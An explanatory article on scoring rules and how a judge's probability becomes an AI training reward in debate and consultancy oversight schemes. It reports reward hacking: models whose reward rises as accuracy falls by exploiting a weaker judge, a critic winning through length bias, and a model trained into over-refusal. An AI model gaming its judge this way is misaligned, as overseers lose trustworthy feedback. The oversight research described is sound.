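# How the choice of scoring rule shapes incentives when a judge's beliefs become an AI's reward

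## What it means to turn a judge's belief into a reward

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists use such rules to compare forecasters. Someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores well if it rains and badly if it stays dry. Researchers also use these formulas to train AI systems. They have a model answer a difficult question, ask a judge how likely the answer is to be correct, and convert the judge's probability into a reward. The judge can be a person or a second model, and the reward can be the probability itself, its logarithm or some other function of it. Training strengthens behaviour that brings more reward, so two conversions of the same belief can teach a model different habits.

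### Rewards with and without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a prompt and produces an output, and a reward function assigns that output a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs with higher rewards more likely, and repeats this over many prompts. Which behaviour is best depends only on the differences between rewards, so a model whose rewards are all negative still learns, by moving towards the least negative ones.

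The standard reward for reasoning models, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. This works well for the final answers to mathematics problems and for code that either passes or fails its tests. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists cases where no such check exists, including proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. Training in these areas relies on ratings from human experts or from other models. Human ratings are expensive, and developers usually collect them in advance, so they describe an earlier version of the model than the one being trained. Ratings from models are cheap, but the models are easier to fool than human experts.

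Another difficulty arises when the judge knows less than the model. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist has little reason to be careful with the parts that the layperson cannot check.

### Debate and consultancy

One response is to hire a second physicist to criticise the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who won, and each agent is trained to win as often as it can. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in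 time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports unaided, because each agent has a reason to raise what the other left out.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. Their agents may choose any answer, and both may choose the same one. Many later experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that the experimenters can count how often the judge reaches the correct answer.

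In consultancy, a single expert with no opponent argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline to compare with debate. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model also argues alone to someone who may be unable to tell true from false. With human experts, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. With GPT-4 as the expert, the two protocols did equally well, so debate's advantage depends on how skilfully the debaters argue.

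Forcing the AI to defend a wrong answer makes consultancy look worse than it might be in real use. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the AI picks the answer it will defend. The weaker language models that served as judges were equally convinced whether the AI had picked correctly or not. Most everyday chatbot use resembles this setting. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is a judge in a consultancy.

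### One belief, several rewards

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), models debated questions about short stories, and the judge could see only quotations from the stories. One question asked why a family was travelling together. Answer A was that they were missionaries hoping to colonise new planets, and answer B was that they hoped to make money. Suppose a judge reads this debate and ends 70% sure of A. Training has to turn that 70% into a reward for each debater, and there is more than one way to do this.

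The crudest choice is to reward only the verdict. If the judge finds A more likely, A's debater gets 1 and the other gets 0, whether the judge's confidence in A is 51% or 99%. In the small image-recognition experiment of Irving and colleagues, the judge was a neural network that gave every digit from 0 to 9 a graded score, but the reward depended only on which of the two claimed digits scored higher.

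Asking for a verdict several times can recover some of the lost detail. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a model judge for its verdict eight times and averaged the votes. If six of the eight went to the model that wrote the solution, that model received 0.75 and its critic 0.25. This share measures how consistently the judge gives the same verdict, which can differ from the probability it assigns to that verdict. For example, a judge who is 70% sure of A and always names the likelier answer would vote for A all eight times.

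If each debater's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer, the debater for A gets 0.7 and its opponent gets 0.3. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, meaning one debater gains only what the other loses. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, describes a variant in which one debater gets a small positive reward and the other a small negative one when the judge is 75% sure of A. Subtracting 0.5 from each probability produces such rewards without changing either debater's incentives.

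If the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability, the two rewards are −0.36 and −1.20. Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters this way but used base-2 logarithms, which multiplies every score by the same constant.

A further option is the log-odds, or logit, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability. At 70% the odds are 7 to 3 and the log-odds are 0.85. The log-odds are zero at 50% and negative below that. This scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide to updating beliefs on evidence, someone starts at even odds and sees three pieces of evidence that shift the log-odds by −1, +2 and +1 in base-2 units. The total is +2, which means odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. On the ordinary probability scale, the same evidence moves a belief by different amounts depending on where it starts. A clue that is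 twice as likely to turn up if A is true as if it is false lifts a judge from 50% to 67%, but from 95% only to about 97%, although both steps are 0.69 in log-odds.

Here is what the debater for A would earn at four final beliefs:

| Judge's belief in A | Bare verdict | Probability | Logarithm | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −2.94 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.85 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.85 |
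| 95% | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.94 |

All four columns reward winning, but they differ in how much they reward each improvement. Raising the judge's belief from 5% to 30% and raising it from 70% to 95% are both gains of 25 points. The probability reward rises by 0.25 for either gain, and the bare verdict reward doesn't change for either. The logarithmic reward rises by 1.79 for the first and 0.31 for the second, so it favors improving a nearly lost case over strengthening a good one. Arnesen and colleagues tried the last three conversions on their own debaters, so people building these systems do face this choice.

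### Three places for a scoring rule

From here on, p is the judge's stated probability that the AI's answer is correct. In a debate, each debater has its own p, and the two sum to 1. S(p, outcome) is a scoring rule, with higher scores always better, and f(p) is a reward that depends only on the judge's belief. A logarithm can appear in either S or f, so it is easy to lose track of who is being graded and against what.

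A scoring rule is traditionally used to grade the person who states the probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a forecaster who quotes a probability and then receives a reward that depends on both the quote and the outcome. Under what statisticians call a strictly proper rule, she maximises her expected reward only by quoting what she really believes. Michael and colleagues applied this to their judges. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round of debate they requested, and the judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average.

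A scoring rule can also be used as an accuracy reward, which grades the AI by the accuracy of the belief its output produces. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reward to train a language model. The model writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. For example, a clinical model might be unsure of a diagnosis. If it writes that the patient certainly has condition A, but the patient has condition B, the doctor's forecast is badly wrong and the reward is very low. If it writes that A has a 60% chance, the penalty is much smaller when the answer is B. The method needs the true answers during training, which Band and colleagues took from existing question-answering datasets.

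A persuasion reward can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. The reward is f(p), which rises with the judge's belief in the AI's answer whether that answer is right or wrong. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, each debater's reward was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's belief in that debater's side, while the judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's belief in the correct answer. Leaving aside the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who ends at 70% for A scores −0.51 if A is correct and −1.74 if B is correct. In both cases, the debater for A scores −0.51 and the debater for B scores −1.74.

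The honesty guarantee for forecasters therefore does not carry over to persuasion rewards. The guarantee concerns a forecaster's expected score, which is the average of her scores across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she believes each one is. Her belief affects her best report only because her score depends on the outcome. A persuasion reward doesn't depend on the outcome, so the AI's own estimate of whether it is right doesn't enter into its expected reward.

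Suppose a model estimates that its answer has a 20% chance of being correct, and it can leave the judge assigning that answer a probability p of either 70% or 20%. Under a logarithmic accuracy reward, the model's expected reward is −1.03 at 70% and −0.50 at 20%, so it gains by letting the judge see how weak the case is. Under the persuasion reward ln p, it receives −0.36 at 70% and −1.61 at 20%, and these rewards would be the same if it estimated its chance of being correct at 99%. Any reward f(p) that increases with p also favors leaving the judge at 70%.

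If a system trained on a persuasion reward is honest, the cause must lie outside the reward formula. In debate, the opponent is supposed to keep the system honest, because the opponent is rewarded for exposing false claims. Consultancy has no opponent, so it relies on the judge's vigilance alone. Developers use persuasion rewards despite this weakness because an accuracy reward requires a known outcome, which is missing in the tasks that most need a judge.

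### Calibration and reward hacking

How closely a persuasion reward follows the truth depends heavily on the judge's calibration, meaning how well the judge's stated probabilities match actual frequencies. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, about 80% of the answers that receive a reward of 0.8 should be correct. A hundred such answers would receive 80 in total, about the same as if an answer key gave 1 to each correct answer. On average, the judge's probability can therefore replace the missing answer key for that group.

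A judge who says 50% about every answer, when half of them are correct, is perfectly calibrated but gives training no way to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Gneiting and Raftery therefore want forecasts to be sharp as well, meaning concentrated on particular outcomes. Calibration also depends on both the forecasts and the events, so a judge who is calibrated on the answers a model writes today can be badly miscalibrated on the answers it writes after a month of training, since training shifts the model toward answers the judge overrates.

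An AI can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without finishing its job and a language model that writes at length because its reward model associates length with quality.

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues measured how models learn to exploit a judge, using mathematics problems whose answers they knew but kept out of the judge-based training. When a model wrote solutions for a weaker, fixed judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less. With a critic arguing against each solution, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer. But a critic trained on the same judge's belief has the same incentive to exploit it. In early runs without a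 word limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length.

A judge can err by approving wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. Elasky and colleagues regard wrongful approval as more harmful, because wrongful rejection only withholds reward from good answers. An experiment by Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, suggests that wrongful rejection can do more damage than that. Their judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that type. When the experimenters blocked the reply "I don't know", the model answered 94% of them correctly, which shows that training had not erased its knowledge of the capitals.

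## How proper scoring rules make an honest probability the best report

Weather services ran into a form of reward hacking long before AI developers did. They graded forecasts by fixed formulas, and in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He called forecasting for the score "playing the system". His remedy was to have forecasters state probabilities, and to grade them with a formula under which they could expect the best score by reporting what they really thought.

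Brier's formula added up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, with scores running from 0 for perfect forecasting to 2 for the worst possible. He tried it on ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best to give a 30% chance of rain every time, for a score of 0.42. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.60, even though no rain was the more common outcome. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to beat the system by stating only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

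### The definition and three rules that meet it

A judge who says how likely an AI's answer is to be correct is in the forecaster's position. Call her private belief q and her stated probability p. Her score will be S(p,1) if the answer turns out to be correct and S(p,0) if it turns out to be wrong. Before she finds out, the score she expects is

q · S(p,1) + (1 − q) · S(p,0).

The rule S is proper if, whatever q is, no report has a higher expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that gives the same score whatever the judge reports and whatever happens is proper, because no report scores higher than the honest one, but it gives her no reason to be honest. A less trivial example is the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the judge called more likely happens and 0 if it doesn't. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but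 not strictly proper, since a judge who believes 70% can report 51%, 70% or 100% and expect the same score.

Both definitions assume that the judge wants the highest expected score and knows her own belief. Either assumption may be false for a real judge. The definitions also don't require her belief to be accurate, so a strictly proper rule gives even a badly informed judge a reason to report her belief honestly.

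Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put that paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy.

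Three strictly proper rules turn up most often:

| Rule | Score if the answer is correct | Score if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln p | ln(1 − p) |
| Quadratic (Brier) | −(1 − p)² | −p² |
| Spherical | p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) |

Good proposed the logarithmic score, and the spherical score comes from psychology. The quadratic score here is half of Brier's score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Many texts use the opposite signs and call the result a loss.

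To check that the logarithmic score is strictly proper, write out the expected score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and differentiate it with respect to the report p. The derivative is

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on q − p. Moving the report toward the belief therefore always raises the expected score, and the only maximum is at p = q.

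For the quadratic score, the expected score is −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², and its derivative is

2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p = 2(q − p).

Again the only maximum is at p = q. Both derivatives equal q − p multiplied by a positive factor, and proper rules differ mainly in that factor.

Geometry shows, without calculus, that an honest report maximizes the expected spherical score. We can draw the report as an arrow from the origin to the point (p, 1 − p), and the belief as an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q). The expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is largest when they point the same way. Since both arrows end on the same straight line, they point the same way only when p = q.

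Take a judge who believes there is a 70% chance that the answer is correct. These are her expected scores for four possible reports, with a linear score added for comparison, which is p if the answer is correct and 1 − p if it is wrong:

| Report | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.250 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.210 | 0.762 | 0.58 |
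| 0.9 | −0.765 | −0.250 | 0.729 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | −0.300 | 0.700 | 0.70 |

All three proper rules give the highest expected score to a report of 0.7, but they penalize other reports differently. The quadratic score penalizes overstating and understating by 20 points equally. The logarithmic score penalizes a report of 0.9 almost twice as much as a report of 0.5, while the spherical score penalizes 0.9 less than 0.5. A report of 1.0 has an expected logarithmic score of minus infinity, because that score has no lower bound.

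Multiplying all scores by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends on the outcome but not on the report, doesn't change which report is best. This is why Michael and colleagues could use base-2 logarithms to score their human judges and subtract 0.05 for each extra round of debate without giving them a reason to misreport their final probability. The deduction is already fixed by the time a judge gives that probability.

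Some other adjustments that look just as harmless make a proper score improper. Atmospheric scientists often convert an average score into a "skill score", which measures the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With a skill score based on the Brier score, though, the advantage from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

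### Why the linear score fails

The linear score is the one that most people would probably write down first. If the answer is correct, a judge who said 80% gets 0.8, and if it is wrong she gets 0.2. Her expected score is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p,

which is a straight line in p. If q is above one half the line slopes upwards all the way, so the best report is 1. If q is below one half the best report is 0. In the table, the judge who believes 70% raises her expected score from 0.58 to 0.70 by claiming certainty. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, describe the same rule as a loss equal to the absolute gap |outcome − p|. Minimising it recovers which outcome is likelier and loses the probability.

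Squaring the gap fixes this, and no other power does. Buja and colleagues prove it for losses of the form |outcome − p|ʳ. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero, for r above 1, gives

p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/(r − 1)),

so the best report has the right odds only if the exponent 1/(r − 1) is 1, which means r = 2. With cubes, a judge who believes 70% should say about 60%. With r = 1.5 she should say about 84%. So a designer who cubes the gap in order to be tougher on large errors will get reports that are too timid.

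Mistakes of this kind reach published work. In survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death, statisticians adapted scoring rules to cases where the study ends before the event happens. Waghmare and Ziegel report that several of these adaptations, including one from 1999, were found in 2022 to be improper.

The linear score is easy to confuse with the probability reward for debaters, since both equal p when the AI's answer is correct. When the answer is wrong, the linear score is 1 − p, but the debater's reward is still p. So the linear score's failure as a way to grade judges doesn't settle whether a debater's reward should be the judge's probability.

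### One convex curve behind every proper rule

Every proper rule can be understood by plotting a report's expected score against the judge's belief q. For a fixed report p, such as 0.7, the plot is a straight line, because the expected score, q · S(p,1) + (1 − q) · S(p,0), is linear in q. The line runs from S(p,0) at q = 0 to S(p,1) at q = 1. Each possible report has its own line.

A judge with belief q will want the report whose line is highest at q. Call that height G(q). The upper edge of a bundle of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. If the rule is proper, the line for report p reaches the upper edge at q = p, and since no line can cross the upper edge, it touches G there as a tangent. The tangent at p has height G(p) and slope G′(p), so following it to the two edges gives the scores:

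S(p,1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) at the right edge, where the answer is correct, and

S(p,0) = G(p) − pG′(p) at the left edge, where it is wrong.

Conversely, any convex curve G gives a proper scoring rule. The tangent to G at p gives the scores for report p, which are its heights at the two edges. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. If the curve has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. McCarthy stated a result of this kind in 1956 and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, so statisticians usually name the representation after one or both of them. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it to forecasts of any kind of quantity.

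For the quadratic score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a convex curve that is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and −0.25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.7, its height is −0.21 and its slope is 0.4. The tangent there reaches −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 at p = 1 and −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49 at p = 0. These equal −(0.3)² and −(0.7)², the quadratic scores for a report of 0.7 when the event happens and when it doesn't.

For the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The slope of G is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. G gets steeper without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, which is why the score's penalties are unlimited.

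The zero-one score has a V-shaped G, equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. All reports above one half share the right arm of the V as their tangent, so a judge can't gain or lose by switching between them. The linear score has the same V as its upper edge, but it is improper because the line for a report of 0.7 meets the V only at q = 0.5 and runs below it everywhere else, including at q = 0.7.

### What a misreport costs

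A judge who believes q and reports p loses the vertical distance, measured at q, between the curve and the tangent at p:

G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)G′(p).

Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence. For the quadratic score it simplifies to (q − p)². For the logarithmic score it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which information theorists use to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.9, the squared gap is 0.04 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.154, which matches the differences in the table.

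Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss from misreporting a belief is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. Believing 0.9 and reporting 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.116, less than the 0.154 for believing 0.7 and reporting 0.9. Savage showed that on yes-or-no questions the quadratic score, up to rescaling, is the only proper rule with a symmetric loss.

For any smooth G, the derivative of the expected score with respect to the report p is (q − p)G″(p), where q is the judge's belief. The positive factor in the two calculus proofs was therefore G″(p), the second derivative of G, which measures how sharply the curve bends. We can call this factor the weight, w(p). It is 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score and 2 for the quadratic score. Buja and colleagues show that a small misreport lowers the expected score by about ½ w(q)(p − q)², so the same small error lowers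 the score more where the weight is larger.

The logarithmic weight is 4 at a probability of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. The quadratic weight is always 2, and the spherical weight falls from 2.8 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at probabilities of 0 and 1. A judge who believes 50% and reports 51% loses 0.0002 under the logarithmic score. If she believes 98% and reports 99%, she loses 0.0039, about twenty times as much. Under the quadratic score, she loses 0.0001 in both cases. The more sensible score depends on whether the difference between 98% and 99% matters.

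Mark Schervish's 1989 version of the representation gives a way to answer that. Suppose that people use the judge's probability to decide whether to accept the AI's answer. Each has a threshold c and accepts if p is above it. Accepting a wrong answer costs this person c, and rejecting a correct one costs 1 − c, so that accepting is the better choice exactly when the true chance is above c. If the answer is correct and the judge said p, everyone whose threshold lies above p wrongly rejects it. Adding up their losses, with w(c) standing for how many people have threshold c, gives

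∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, taken from p to 1.

With w(c) = 2 this is (1 − p)², and with w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) it is −ln p. A judge's penalty is therefore the total harm her report does to a population of users, and choosing a proper rule means choosing that population. The quadratic score distributes users evenly over all thresholds, while the logarithmic score concentrates them near 0, where users accept an answer with even a slight chance of being right, and near 1, where they require near-certainty.

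### Choosing the weight directly

If the weight is what distinguishes proper rules, a designer can start from the weight and work out the rule afterwards. Buja and colleagues proposed a family of weights with two adjustable numbers, which they called the beta family after the probability distribution of the same shape:

w(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

Setting both α and β to 0 gives the logarithmic score, and setting both to 1 gives half the quadratic score. As α and β increase together, the weight concentrates around one half, and the rule approaches one that scores only whether the report is on the correct side of one half. Setting both to −½ gives a rule implicit in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Its penalty for assigning probability p to a correct answer is √((1 − p)/p). For a report of 1%, the penalty is about 9.9, compared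 with 4.6 under the logarithmic score.

The two numbers needn't be equal. With α = 3 and β = 1, the weight is p², which favours high thresholds. A judge who is certain that a wrong answer is correct loses 1/4, and one who is certain that a correct answer is wrong loses 1/12. That ratio would suit a designer who agrees with Elasky and colleagues that approving wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. The unequal penalties give the judge no reason to report less than she believes, because the rule is still strictly proper. A designer who wants caution can act only on high probabilities, without changing the probabilities themselves.

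Concentrating the weight, however, can make the reward for honesty too small to notice over much of the range. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, consider α = 30 and β = 90, which puts nearly all the weight around 0.25. Under this rule, a forecaster who always says 85% and one who always says 50% get practically the same score. The rule is still strictly proper because its curves are never perfectly flat.

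### Three or more answers

So far there have been only two outcomes, so the probability of one determines the probability of the other. With three candidate answers, a judge also has to divide the remaining probability between the answers she thinks less likely, and scoring rules differ in whether that division counts toward her score.

Suppose two judges both give answer A 50%. The first gives B and C 25% each, and the second gives B 50% and C nothing. Answer A turns out to be correct. Both judges get a logarithmic score of ln 0.5 = −0.693. Under the version of the quadratic score that subtracts the squared error for each of the three answers, the first judge gets −0.375 and the second gets −0.5. The first judge also gets the higher spherical score.

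Statisticians call a score local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper local rule, apart from rescaling and added constants. Suppose the score is a smooth function g of that one probability. A judge with beliefs q₁, q₂ and q₃ chooses reports p₁, p₂ and p₃ that add up to 1 and maximise the expected score, q₁g(p₁) + q₂g(p₂) + q₃g(p₃). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the expected score, so q₁g′(p₁), q₂g′(p₂) and q₃g′(p₃) must all be equal. If honesty is optimal, this holds when the reports equal the beliefs, so x·g′(x) must take the same value at x = q₁, q₂ and q₃, for all beliefs that add up to 1. Any two probabilities can each appear in a set of beliefs with the same third probability, if the third is small enough, so x·g′(x)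 must be the same constant k everywhere. Then g′(x) = k/x, and g(x) is k ln x plus a constant.

With only two outcomes, the condition requires only that x·g′(x) have the same value at x and 1 − x. The quadratic score meets it because x·g′(x) = 2x(1 − x), which is symmetric in x and 1 − x. Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic score in a debate between two fixed answers.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved the result in the 1960s for differentiable scores. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the differentiability assumption is unnecessary, and uses the simpler theorem to argue for the logarithmic rule. The argument's strength depends on whether locality is desirable. The statistician José Bernardo held that it is, at least for judging a scientist's final conclusions, but Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable. They note that atmospheric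 scientists have proposed scores that, unlike local ones, give credit for near misses. Under such a score, if the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecast concentrated on 19 does better than one concentrated on 5. Among rival answers to a factual question, often no wrong answer is meaningfully nearer the truth than another, which makes locality easier to accept.

### What properness leaves open

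A proper scoring rule makes a judge's actual belief its best report, but properness alone doesn't determine how to compare two honest judges who are both partly wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

Earlier researchers had mostly found that the popular rules give similar rankings. Merkle and Steyvers looked for differences in public forecasts about world events. They ranked ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions, first by Brier score and then by logarithmic score. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The forecaster who came third under the Brier score came last under the logarithmic score because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. Ten people is a small sample, so 0.15 may not be typical. But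 the result does show that a developer choosing the best of several judges could pick a different one by switching from one strictly proper rule to another.

Properness also doesn't determine how much work a judge will do. Any strictly proper rule gives her some reason to learn more. If she reports now with belief q, she expects a score of G(q). If she reads more first, her belief will move up or down, and because G is convex, her expected score is higher than G(q). But the size of this gain depends on the rule, and she has to weigh it against the effort of reading.

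Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues faced this trade-off whenever they considered asking for another round. Suppose a judge is at 70% and thinks another round is equally likely to move her to 60% or 80%. Her expected base-2 score rises by about 0.035, less than the 0.05 penalty for the round, so she should stop. If she thinks it is equally likely to move her to 55% or 85%, the gain is 0.08 and she should ask for the round.

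Multiplying the score by a positive constant changes this calculation, but an honest probability is still the best report. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post about prediction markets, discusses markets designed by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The post shows that when the score is logarithmic, the constant multiplying the logarithm is the price the market pays per unit of information. A developer who wants judges to read more carefully can use a larger constant and keep the same scoring rule.

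The shape of the scoring rule affects where a judge directs her effort. If a judge gives an AI's answer a 50% chance of being correct, a check that would settle the question for certain raises her expected score by 0.693 under the natural-log score and by 0.25 under the quadratic score. If she is already at 98%, the gains are 0.098 and 0.0196. The gain at 98% is 14% of the gain at 50% under the logarithmic score and 8% under the quadratic, so the logarithmic score gives her more reason to keep checking answers she is already nearly sure about.

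## How probabilities are obtained from human and model judges

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a judge does best by reporting her true beliefs, provided she understands the rule, knows what she believes and wants a high score. Real judges can fail to meet any of these conditions, and a model judge can give different probabilities depending on how the developer asks. The AI's reward therefore depends both on how the developer obtains the probability and on the formula applied to it.

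### People judging debates

Michael and colleagues tested human judges in 413 sessions in 2023. Their 19 participants, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Debaters could read the whole story, while judges saw only the arguments and the passages debaters quoted, which averaged 3.5% of the story in human debates. Judges could rarely guess the answer in advance, and in 91% of debates their initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

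After each round, the judge entered a probability for each answer and decided whether to stop. A bar chart on her screen showed the score she would get if she stopped then, depending on which answer was correct. Her hourly wage was fixed, so her score affected only her place on the leaderboard.

The judge earned a base-2 logarithmic score minus 0.05 for each extra round, which gave her a reason to report her final probability honestly. Debaters also saw her probabilities after earlier rounds, but these were not scored, so she lost nothing by misreporting them. She might feign doubt, for example, to draw more evidence from a debater she already believed. Michael and colleagues argue that judges had no reason to misreport these probabilities, because the rule would be proper at those points too, but a proper rule only discourages misreporting of the probabilities it scores.

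These were the results:

| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten-point bands of confidence, with more weight given to bands that contain more judgments.

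A judge who says 50% and leaves at once scores −1, which is better than the average judge did in three of the four settings. The deduction for extra rounds, which Michael and colleagues give as the reason, explains only part of this. Human consultancies lasted four rounds on average, for a deduction of at most 0.2, and without it their average score would still have been roughly −1. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always assigned 74% to her chosen answer would have averaged −0.83 before deductions. The rest of the loss came from judges whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

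Most of the miscalibration was between 90% and 100%, where judges were overconfident in every setting. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. A judge who says 99% when her real chance of being right is 88% has an expected log score (base 2) of −0.81, compared with −0.53 for saying 88%. Below 90%, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

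Judges also stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after a single round, and in another 8% they stopped immediately after changing sides, before anyone could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of another round discouraged judges from continuing, and that their formula didn't account for this.

The 0.05 deduction may also have been too large. They chose it reasoning that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if her confidence rose by only two points, and her expected score does rise by 0.067 between 90% and 92%. But a judge who expects to end at 92% should already be saying 92%. An honest judge at 90% has to allow for her confidence moving either way. If upward and downward moves of equal size are equally likely, each must be about 7.5 points for the round to raise her expected score by 0.05.

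### What economists found about paying for honesty

Economists often pay people for their forecasts according to a scoring rule. The usual proofs then assume the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning that she values each additional dollar equally. Most people are risk-averse and will give up some expected money for a safer payment.

Suppose the payment follows the quadratic rule, with x₁ dollars if the event happens and x₀ if it doesn't. If u is the value she places on money and q is her belief, her best report p satisfies

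p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) · u′(x₁)/u′(x₀).

When p is above one half, x₁ is the larger payment. A risk-averse person values an additional dollar less when she already has more, so the last fraction is below 1, and this moves her report towards 50%. Suppose her utility is the square root of her payment, and she receives 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. If she believes the event has an 80% chance, her best report is about 74%.

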